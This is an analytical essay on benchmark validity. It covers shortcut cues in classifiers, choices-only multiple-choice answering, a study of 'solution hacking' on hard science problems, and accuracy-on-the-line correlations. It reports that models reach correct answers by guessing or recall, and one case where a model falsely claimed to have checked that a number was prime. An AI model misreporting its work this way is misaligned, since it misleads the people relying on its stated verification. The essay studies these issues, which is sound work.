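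These were small models, fine-tuned for one task, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI after ordinary training, but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. Training designed to discount cues found by the researchers' method raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though it varied a lot between runs. The MNLI score fell by less than a point, so it barely reflected the change in the model.

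Developers of general-purpose models can't afford to train 100 copies of each and compare them, so they and their users see only one of the models that the training method could have produced. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating the result of a stress test (a test under deliberately changed conditions) as a fact about that one trained model, not about the method. If that applies to large models too, a new release could match the old one's score and still fail in different cases.

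### What the score leaves out

Suppose that a model follows a cue on a share s of the items, and that the cue gives the right answer with probability v. On the remaining items the model uses some other method, which is right with probability r. Its accuracy is then

s × v + (1 − s) × r.

Two models with very different values of s can get the same score:

| | s | r | Accuracy when v = 0.95 | Accuracy when v = 0.5 |
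|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.85 | 93% | 57% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.925 | 93% | 84% |

When v falls by 0.45, accuracy falls by s × 0.45, which is 36 points for A and 9 for B. So s measures how sensitive the model's accuracy is to the cue. A tester couldn't work out s from a score of 93%, even knowing that v was 0.95, because any value of s from 0 to almost 0.98 would fit with a suitable r. A test can also favour the wrong model. If the cue were right on every test item, A would score 97% and B 94%.

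If v stays at 0.95, the two models remain equally accurate. If v varies between uses, B's advantage is 0.6 × (0.95 − the average v). Suppose one request in ten comes from a setting where v is 0.5. The average v is then 0.905, and B is ahead by 2.7 points. Plenty of buyers would accept that difference for a cheaper model. But the losses aren't spread evenly, and someone whose requests all come from that setting will get 57% accuracy from A, despite its test result of 93%.

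The two views disagree on two questions of fact. The first is whether v is stable across everything people do with a general-purpose model. If it is, the outcome view is right. If it isn't, the second question is whether anyone can measure s. If testers can, they have a warning that they didn't get from the score. If they can't, the route view may be true but of little use to someone choosing between A and B.

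Testers can fairly easily estimate s, the share of items on which a model relies on a cue, if they already know about the cue. Let r be the accuracy of the model's other method. Accuracy is s + (1 − s) × r on items where the cue is always right and (1 − s) × r on items where it is always wrong, so the difference between the two is s. For word overlap, this gives values from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 across the 100 copies of BERT, whose MNLI scores differed by about a point. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the other method does equally well on both kinds of item, and the misleading pairs may well be harder.

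The main difficulty is cues that nobody has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues ran their copies of BERT through a set of stress tests covering spelling errors, negation, antonyms and other features. Except among some tests aimed at the same weakness, a model's result on one test was a poor guide to its result on another. A tester therefore gets a separate value of s for each cue on her list, and no value for cues she hasn't thought of.

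The formula also quantifies the gap in the missing-cue version of the outcome view. If the cue disappears and the model falls back on its other method, A is right 85% of the time and B 92.5%. A's accuracy drops to 57% when the cue is still present but no longer means much. D'Amour and colleagues similarly argue that whether the kidney model's reliance on lab orders causes trouble depends on "how stable this signal is in the deployment context".

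All this assumes that r stays the same when conditions change, which it often won't. If the new questions are harder for any method, both models will get worse, and the drop won't be evidence of shortcuts.

### Trust, and applying an algorithm

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reaching an answer for the right reason matters in fields where people can't verify the answers, and the formula helps to explain why. Unlike someone who checks every answer, a person who can't check won't notice when v falls and will keep trusting the old score.

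*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell also co-wrote, tested models on visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code for each colour, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different rule: sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

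In another puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest colours and return the one with the second-lowest code. This rule also fitted the examples, and this time it gave the right answer. A grader who saw only the final grids would pass Claude and fail Gemini, although both rules depended on how the colours were numbered. Claude's rule might give a different answer if the colours were renumbered, even though a person would see the same puzzle.

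Beger and colleagues avoid calling such rules incorrect, since they fit the examples. A model's stated rule may also differ from what it did, though the stated rules matched the output grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

Linzen's standard, that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, would rule out both of these solutions. In the formula, a model that meets this standard has an s of 0 and an r close to 1 on both large and small instances. His laboratory tested for something like this in *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which gave eight models a set of formal grammar rules and a string of symbols, and asked whether the rules could generate the string. Known algorithms always give the answer, but they need more steps for larger grammars and longer strings.

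Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to nearly chance on the larger grammars. Some worked for less time on the harder cases. Where Petty and colleagues could read the written reasoning, it often shifted from carrying out an algorithm to guessing by rules of thumb. If that is what happened, s isn't a fixed property of a model but rose with difficulty, and an estimate from easy problems would have been too low.

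These results call for caution because the written reasoning may not reflect what a model is doing, and the models date from the spring of 2025. Bubeck dismissed similar results from researchers at Apple, telling Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He was talking about Apple's tests, not Linzen's, but the age of the models is a fair objection to both.

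### Whether breadth removes the cues

The strongest objection to the route view is that few of the cues available to a general-purpose model would hold throughout training and testing and then fail in use. Word overlap predicts entailment well within MNLI, but trillions of words of training text from all sorts of sources will include many sentences where it misleads, and a suite of several hundred tests would probably include some too.

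Some of the evidence for the route view supports this objection. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training sets covering more linguistic phenomena might reduce the variation they found. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger models with more data have done better on many stress tests, roughly in line with their ordinary scores. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the training data and kept the other settings fixed. Data that resembled the benchmarks raised scores on narrow tests, while data chosen to widen coverage improved generalisation. This supports the objection as far as training goes, but it is less helpful to someone who has only the scores. Zou and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance is not enough to characterise what a model can do.

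Broadly trained models can still rely on some of these cues. D'Amour and colleagues also tested an image network first trained on a much larger set of pictures. Its 30 fine-tuned copies varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3, fine-tuned on MNLI, did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that is much smaller than GPT-3.

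*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is the most direct test. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model already trained on about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The fine-tuning data was constructed so that every subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models were right 92% to 94% of the time with a subject's usual pattern, but 40% to 51% of the time with a pattern borrowed from another subject. The largest model did no better than the smallest.

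The Paris question isn't typical of what Shaib and colleagues found. When they filled the familiar patterns with random words, these models gave the expected answer at most 24% of the time. When they used words of opposite meaning instead, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time.

The weakness of most of these studies is that the cue came from narrow training added after the broad training. They show that broad training doesn't protect a model from picking up a cue later, but developers give a general assistant far more varied later training than MNLI or a constructed set of sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models as released, where it was uneven. When they switched patterns on one set of questions about the sentiment of short messages, a version of OLMo-2 fell from 85% to 48%. On a set of inference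 questions, the much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81%. This evidence partly supports the objection. Broad training probably lowers s for many cues, but nobody has shown that it lowers s for all of them.

Broad testing has its own problem, because different tests can share a cue. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied small models trained on a dataset called SQuAD to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Researchers often test such models on other question-answering datasets to see whether they generalise. The team measured how much each model depended on five known cues, such as a phrase's distance from words in the question, by comparing its accuracy on items where the cue helps and items where it doesn't. They then checked whether the other datasets ranked the models in the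 same order.

On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the TriviaQA dataset scored 0.81, compared with 0.70 for SQuAD's own test, but SearchQA scored only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. A developer who relied on the wrong dataset could have chosen a model that depended 23% more on the cues than the most robust model did. New models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's cues, in some cases about five times as heavily. The datasets shared many of the same cues even though they came from different places.

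In defense of the outcome view, the average over all five datasets did slightly better than SQuAD alone, at 0.76, so breadth helped a little, at least with small models and known cues. But if v is about 0.95 on every test in a suite, adding more such tests will only confirm the 93%.

A cue can also stay hidden because it matters to only a few test items. If it affects 5% of the items in a suite, a model like A could fall from 93% to 57% on those items and lose just 1.8 points overall. A tester who scored those items separately would see the problem immediately, but she would need a reason to group them.

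Supporters of the route view also reply that a widely used model is exposed to more kinds of change. Suppose a model has 200 different uses, and a particular cue has a 1% chance of failing in each, independently of the others. The cue then has an 87% chance of failing in at least one use, compared with 1% if the model had a single use.

The cue is no more likely to fail any particular user than before, and on average it still fails in only 1% of uses. But the failure is harder to find, because the model's maker would have to check 200 uses, some of which she won't have heard of.

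## Two disputed cases of correct answers reached by unintended routes

When a model predicts that one sentence implies another because they share the same words, few people object to calling that a shortcut. Other unintended routes require knowledge and reasoning, sometimes more than the intended route would, and researchers disagree about how to decide whether these still count as shortcuts. They have argued most about models that pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question, and about models that solve hard science problems by search, recall or guesswork.

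### Answering without the question

In a choices-only test, a model is given the answer options of a multiple-choice item but not the question. In one case, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal. It judged that schools ask about renewable resources more often than metals, guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", and chose trees.

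In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models on 1,000 random items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (college-level questions in 57 subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without written reasoning. They prompted each model to use "any strategy necessary".

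Every model did well above chance from the answer options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right this way, while random guessing would get about 25%. Written reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the models could see the question. When the researchers made GPT-5 Mini reason for longer, its choices-only score barely rose.

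To find out how the models did it, one of the researchers read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning on ARC items, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones, and sorted the strategies into types:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass
- naming a property that some options share
- inferring the missing question
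- following a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the examples and agreed on 93%. Balepur and colleagues regard only the shallow cues as clearly problematic, since the other strategies use skills the test was meant to measure, or go beyond them. They treat the written reasoning as soft evidence because it may not show how the model reached its answer.

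On ARC, the question the model guessed in its reasoning matched the original in meaning 83% of the time when its answer was right, but only 9% of the time when its answer was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

Part of this difference is unsurprising, since a model that has guessed the right grade-school question will usually know the answer. Trying to infer the question did not by itself predict success on either benchmark. Balepur and colleagues also can't rule out that some of these items were in the models' training data, although none of the guesses matched the original question word for word. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always rely on crude tricks when they answer correctly from the choices alone.

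On ARC, reasoning that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure, so whether the researchers classed a strategy as skilled or shallow didn't indicate how reliable it was.

That distinction is also less clear than it seems. In one ARC item, the options for best demonstrating an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues call this shallow, but the model that chose trees also picked the odd one out. The difference is that science teachers care whether a resource is renewable, not whether an object belongs in a kitchen, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the test is for.

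The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove. Gemini chose the glass bottle, as the only option that neither heats nor preserves things, and got the item wrong. The shallow route failed this test of transfer, though the test was only a single item. The more skilled route also has a weakness, because it relies on the habits of people who write school tests. "Trees" would have been wrong if the missing question had asked for a metal.

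### What the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can learn to pick the right answer from multiple-choice options alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to do this and tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
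|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Its makers wanted to reduce flaws of this kind, and models prompted without the question score lower on it than on HellaSwag. But the trained classifier scored higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag compared with 87% on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four, but a language model wrote the extra wrong answers and seems to have left traces that a classifier can learn.

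Some of the cues are easy to see. In one biology item, the right option is much longer than the others. In a chemistry item about the total change in entropy when a gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature, nine options are in joules per kelvin, and the right answer is "0" with no unit.

When given that whole item, Gemma 3 27B calculated the entropy change of the gas alone, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2. The total also includes the surroundings, and in a reversible expansion the two changes cancel, so the correct answer was zero. That was the only option without a unit, but the model didn't use this cue.

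Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model shown the question need not rely on such cues. Their classifiers measure how good a cue is (v in the earlier formula), not how often a model follows it (s). Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone when the researchers prompted it without fine-tuning, and 41% after fine-tuning. The 93% on GoldenSwag is good evidence of a flaw in the benchmark, but weak evidence about how any general-purpose model got its score there.

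There is a little evidence on what models do when they can see the question. Balepur and colleagues also read the reasoning their models produced when given the same items with the question included. They found some shallow remarks, such as that certain speeds were too fast for a turtle, but these usually came after the model had solved the problem.

### Whether inferring the question should count

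*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between skilled and shallow guessing as a rule for auditing benchmarks. Three strong models try to answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. The toolkit counts the item as having a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the original.

This changes some verdicts. On the original TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but the toolkit found shortcuts in only 6% of the items. On GoldenSwag it found them in 34%, slightly more than the 31% on HellaSwag. The figures of 93% and 34% for GoldenSwag are compatible because a classifier trained on the benchmark can learn regularities that a general-purpose model has had no chance to learn.

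The rule depends on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. GPT-5 makes that decision for the toolkit. It agreed with human labels 82% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (84%). That level of agreement is reasonable for auditing a whole benchmark, but a verdict on a single item could easily be wrong.

If models exploited these shortcuts during ordinary testing, they should do better on the items that have them. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues tested ten models with the questions visible and found no such advantage. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, accuracy was 73% on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. The difference almost vanished when they pooled all the items, and removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models. The items may differ in difficulty, which could hide some benefit from the shortcuts. Still,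 choices-only accuracy is not enough evidence that shortcuts inflate the scores of current models.

All this leaves out the people who use the models, who seldom supply four options. Someone who wants to know why a reaction gives off heat types the question, so a model's ability to infer a missing question doesn't help her. That ability is a real skill and does her no harm, but she needs to know whether the model would have scored as well if the test had left the options out.

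Chandak and colleagues gave models the questions without the answer options and had another model compare each free-form answer with the reference answer. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so two of the researchers selected those that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer. They kept 126 of the 198 very hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Without the options, accuracy on these questions fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best score was 60%. The rankings also changed, with GPT-4.1 Nano rising and Llama-4 Scout falling considerably.

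The drop doesn't measure shortcuts, because options can also help in legitimate ways. They show how precise an answer should be, and they let a model detect an arithmetic mistake when its result isn't listed. This would also explain why removing options can change a ranking when removing the items with shortcuts doesn't.

Whichever of these explains the drop, the multiple-choice score was too high for the user's purpose. That is consistent with the outcome view, and Chandak and colleagues give a reason close to that view for abandoning multiple choice. They argue that a benchmark should grade the free-form answers people actually get from a model. Someone who holds the route view would recommend the same test, but could also have predicted which way the scores would move.

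Some people do give a model options to choose from. A doctor may ask which of four drugs suits a patient, or a manager which of four bids to accept. Unlike on a test, nobody has arranged for exactly one option to be right and the other three to be plausible mistakes. Ruling out a harmful drug is still useful, but guessing what an examiner had in mind is not. Both strategies take skill, and Balepur and colleagues count both as less problematic than a shallow cue. So the skill a strategy takes is a poor guide to whether it will work outside the test, though an examiner can learn something from it about what the model can do.

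### Letting experts decide

Ren and colleagues leave the decision to experts in the subject. In their formal definition, every problem has a set of strategies that experts accept as legitimate ways of using the skill the problem targets. The set can include methods that the problem's author never thought of. A correct solution is a hack if, at an essential step, it replaces the targeted skill with a strategy outside the set. The three questions about suspect solutions described earlier are meant to help an expert decide what belongs in the set.

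Nobody wrote these sets down. Instead, 21 experts with PhDs followed written guidelines to label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each solution had a single judge, who later rechecked the verdict for errors, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would agree. The definition refers to what "domain experts accept", but each label records what one expert accepted, and the experts marked some cases as close calls.

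Two chemistry solutions suggest where the line falls between a clean solution and a hacked one. Both identify a metal salt by trying candidates. In the one that counts as clean, the model first uses the data to derive an equation for the mass of the metal, then tries iron, checks it against all the information given and uses the equation to exclude other metals. In the hacked one, the model recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that it is 81% metal by mass, as the problem requires, and stops without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

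The complaint is stronger here than against the search for six primes, where a theorem guarantees that only one set of primes fits. Nothing guarantees that only one thallium salt is 81% metal, so a chemist who used this method would eventually name the wrong one. Even a user who cares only about results therefore has reason to object to it.

Ren and colleagues took 226 solutions with correct answers and ran a checker that looks only for wrong steps. It flagged 53% of the clean solutions, which makes it much too strict to replace experts. But it also flagged 85% of the hacked ones, so most of those may contain an ordinary mistake as well, and experts may not always be needed to spot a bad solution.

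The verdict also depends on the purpose of the test. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their automatic detector on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions because the models had recalled the answers. Recall is the intended method in a knowledge quiz, and they advise against using the detector there. Experts who can say how people in their field solve a problem still need a test's designers to tell them what the test is for.

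### How common solution hacking is

The experts labelled 35.2% of the solutions as hacked, with rates of 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic check flagged as suspicious, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models hack.

To check more solutions, they built a detector in which three language models read each solution and vote. If one of the three wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and they must agree. The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

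The rise is real but smaller than these figures imply. Only strong models were given the textbook problems, while the 11 models given the harder problems included some much weaker ones. When only the strongest current version in each family is counted, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the rates either. PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, had a rate of only 16%, possibly because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

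On the two harder levels, the detector flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of the answers that outcome scoring would mark correct. Ren and colleagues subtract the flagged answers to get the derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all items that a model answers correctly without solution hacking. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, falls from 48.1% to 38.0%.

They describe all their hack rates as lower bounds, because the detector missed more hacks than it invented. Of the labelled solutions that entered this comparison, it wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean ones (17%) and missed 40 of 103 hacked ones (39%). But whether misses outnumber false flags depends on how many hacks there are to miss. If h is the true share of hacked solutions, the detector should flag a share of

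0.61 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h).

When half of the solutions are hacked, this gives 39%, which is too low. When a tenth are hacked, it gives 21%, more than double the true rate. The two kinds of error balance when h is about 30%. Below that, the detector over-counts, and several of the published rates are below 30%.

This doesn't show that those rates are too high, because the detector's error rates evidently vary. The formula implies that the detector should flag at least 17% of any set of solutions, even one with no hacks, but it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, so false flags must be much rarer there.

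In choosing solutions to label, the researchers also over-represented those the earlier check had flagged. A clean solution that one automatic check wrongly flags is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another, so the 17% is probably too high for ordinary clean solutions. By the same reasoning, the 39% is probably too low for ordinary hacked ones. Both corrections make under-counting more likely, which supports the researchers' claim.

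In an appendix, Ren and colleagues correct for the sampling. The correction uses the earlier check, which was a single model, and covers only the three models whose solutions the experts had labelled. It raises the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to about 22% in physics, and from 21% to about 38% in chemistry. Putting Ren and colleagues' overall error rates for each subject into the same formula gives 33% in mathematics, 21% in physics and 33% in chemistry. The increases in mathematics and chemistry may therefore be smaller than they report, but the rate still rises in all three subjects.

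Strong models, then, plausibly hack hard problems at least as often as the detector indicates. This is less certain for the flagged shares of correct answers, because the study reports no separate error rates for those. If the detector wrongly flagged a few correct solutions from a model that never hacked, the model's derivation-adjusted accuracy would still be lower than its ordinary accuracy. The figure for Gemini is only 8.2%, so such mistakes could account for most of it.

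The rates also depend on the judge. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Automatic judges can also accept work that only looks rigorous. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automatic judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

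### What happened when prompts forbade it

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could solve the problems without the hacks. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four different prompts that discouraged hacking, and allowed the models to abstain if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. The strictest prompt required the model to name its method before starting, mark every key step as derived or guessed, and abstain if any key step was a guess. It also forbade search and guessing.

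| Prompt | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of banned shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Proof that the answer is necessary | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Grading rule, with search allowed where intended | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The researchers argue that if the hacked answers had reflected real ability, the models would have derived them once the prompt ruled out the shortcut, and derivation-adjusted accuracy would have risen. Instead, it stayed flat under the three milder prompts and fell under the strictest. This is fair evidence that part of the models' score depends on these methods and that the models often could not produce an acceptable derivation without them.

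The strictest prompt also led the models to produce fewer good solutions. Their accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 3.4 were for answers of a kind that the detector classifies as properly derived. In physics, where there had been little hacking to remove, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Evidently, models sometimes abstained on problems they could have solved.

On easier problems, forbidding shortcuts sometimes raised derivation-adjusted accuracy instead of lowering it. On competition mathematics, it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the models had to prove that their answers were necessary. In some of these cases, the models seem to have taken a shortcut even though they could have derived the answer, so taking a shortcut does not prove that a model lacks the skill.

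The researchers based both the detector and the prompts on the experts' labels. A model that follows one of these prompts will therefore tend to write solutions that the detector passes, whether or not its method has improved. This problem does not affect the fall in accuracy, because the researchers graded the answers separately.

None of this shows that the forbidden methods are unreliable. A mathematician would also solve fewer problems without her computer, but that wouldn't show that the computer had given her wrong answers.

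### Whether the hacked routes fail

On the outcome view, it matters how often a hacked solution is right. This can be calculated from the rates Ren and colleagues report, though they don't tabulate it for every model.

| Model | Flagged, all solutions | Flagged, correct solutions | Right when flagged | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 21% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 21% | 43% | 42% |
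| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14% | 8% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 24% | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 44% | 7% | 14% |

Flagged solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were right about as often as other solutions, while those from the other three models were right only about half as often. Knowing that a solution was hacked would therefore give a user good reason to doubt it if it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but hardly any if it came from Claude Opus 4.7.

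We can't tell from these percentages how much of the difference is due to the method and how much to the difficulty of the problems. Models may guess when a problem is too hard for them, and flagged solutions would then be wrong more often even if guessing were the best method available. Ren and colleagues find that weaker models hack more often when they can't solve a problem cleanly. The detector's mistakes also make the comparison less reliable.

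The percentages also describe a single set of problems under a single set of conditions. On the route view, the hacked routes should fail more often when conditions change, but the study, including its 13 appendices, doesn't test this. The researchers varied the models, subjects, difficulty and prompts, but they didn't change a problem to make a particular shortcut fail and then compare the solutions that had relied on it with those that hadn't.

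As the thallium problem suggests, a tester could choose a mass fraction that two salts share and add one more fact that tells them apart. A model that stops at the first memorized salt with the right fraction would often name the wrong one, while a model that works through the candidates would find both and use the extra fact to choose.

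## Whether test scores alone predict performance under changed conditions

A tester would learn little from changing the thallium problem if she could already predict the result from the models' ordinary scores. The route view holds only if such predictions sometimes fail. In image recognition, these predictions have often been very accurate.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 image models. They measured each model's accuracy on new pictures of the kind it had trained on and on pictures that differed in some way, then plotted one against the other, with a dot for each model. For most of the changes they tested, the dots lay close to a line, which means a model's accuracy on the familiar kind of picture was a good guide to its accuracy on the changed kind.

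| Training pictures | Changed pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of object | New pictures collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
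| Wildlife photographs, models already trained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for. Miller and colleagues stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, which makes the lines straighter. On CIFAR-10, all the models followed the same line, from modern neural networks to old methods that look up the most similar training pictures. Training a model for longer, or on more pictures of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

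Models usually did worse on the changed pictures, but the line relating the two scores made it possible to predict a new model's accuracy on those pictures from its ordinary score, without knowing which cues it used. This is good evidence for the outcome view.

The relation was weaker when the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, with R² falling to 0.44. It was also loose on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the model has to detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. This exception matters more than the noise, because a move to a new hospital also exposed the pneumonia network.

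### A general factor in benchmark scores

The closest parallel for language models is that those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers have also asked how well a single number for each model, a "general factor", could summarize all its scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one number approximates the scores on 39 benchmarks well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another dataset. Krakauer (2026), in *The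 Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Moving from a mathematics benchmark to a coding benchmark is a change of conditions, so these correlations give a buyer some reassurance. But they depend heavily on which models are compared. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which inflates the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. A buyer usually compares a few recent models of similar strength, so knowing that large new models beat small old ones won't help her choose between them.

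Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark, its typical prediction error is half the standard deviation of those scores, because the square root of the remaining 25% is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 16 points, predictions will typically be off by about 8, which is often more than the gap between rival frontier models.

### The same ranking with different losses

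A high correlation across models also doesn't show how much any one model's score will fall when conditions change. The table gives invented scores for five models on an ordinary test and after three different shifts.

| Model | Ordinary test | Mild shift | Severe shift | Uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 30% | 47% |
| C | 70% | 68% | 40% | 49% |
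| D | 80% | 78% | 50% | 78% |
| E | 90% | 88% | 60% | 80% |

The models' ranking never changes, so the rank correlation between the ordinary test and each shift is 1. Every model loses 2 points under the mild shift and 30 under the severe one, yet in both cases the scores lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the ordinary test scores. Under the uneven shift, R² is still 0.82, although model C loses 21 points and model D only 2.

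The ordinary test is enough for a buyer who only wants the best of the five models, since E scores highest in every case. A buyer deciding whether E is good enough to use without supervision needs to know whether it will score 88% or 60%. She could find out which line applies by testing a few other models under the new conditions, as Miller and colleagues did. People who use a general-purpose model for something new usually don't have such results.

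### When a higher score goes with worse transfer

Models that score higher on familiar data can even perform worse under changed conditions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used the Camelyon17 images to test ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten more seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. Within nearly all of the ten groups, the models that did better on the hospitals seen in training tended to do worse on the new one.

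The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, and the pattern was much clearer when Teney and colleagues added models trained by a method that pushes them to rely on different features. The downward slopes disappeared when they put all ten groups on one plot and kept only the models trained for ten passes over the training data. They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because those studies sampled too narrow a range of models. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

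The earlier formula shows how this can happen. If a cue is more accurate than a model's other method on the test but less accurate after the shift, relying more on the cue raises the test score and lowers the score after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make the correlation between the two scores negative.

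This doesn't mean that reversal is typical. Many of Teney and colleagues' clearest examples are versions of a single network, some of them deliberately unusual, and a buyer would rarely have to choose between those. But a developer does when deciding how long to train a network. If reversal occurs there, choosing the version with the highest ordinary score would mean passing over the ones that transfer best.

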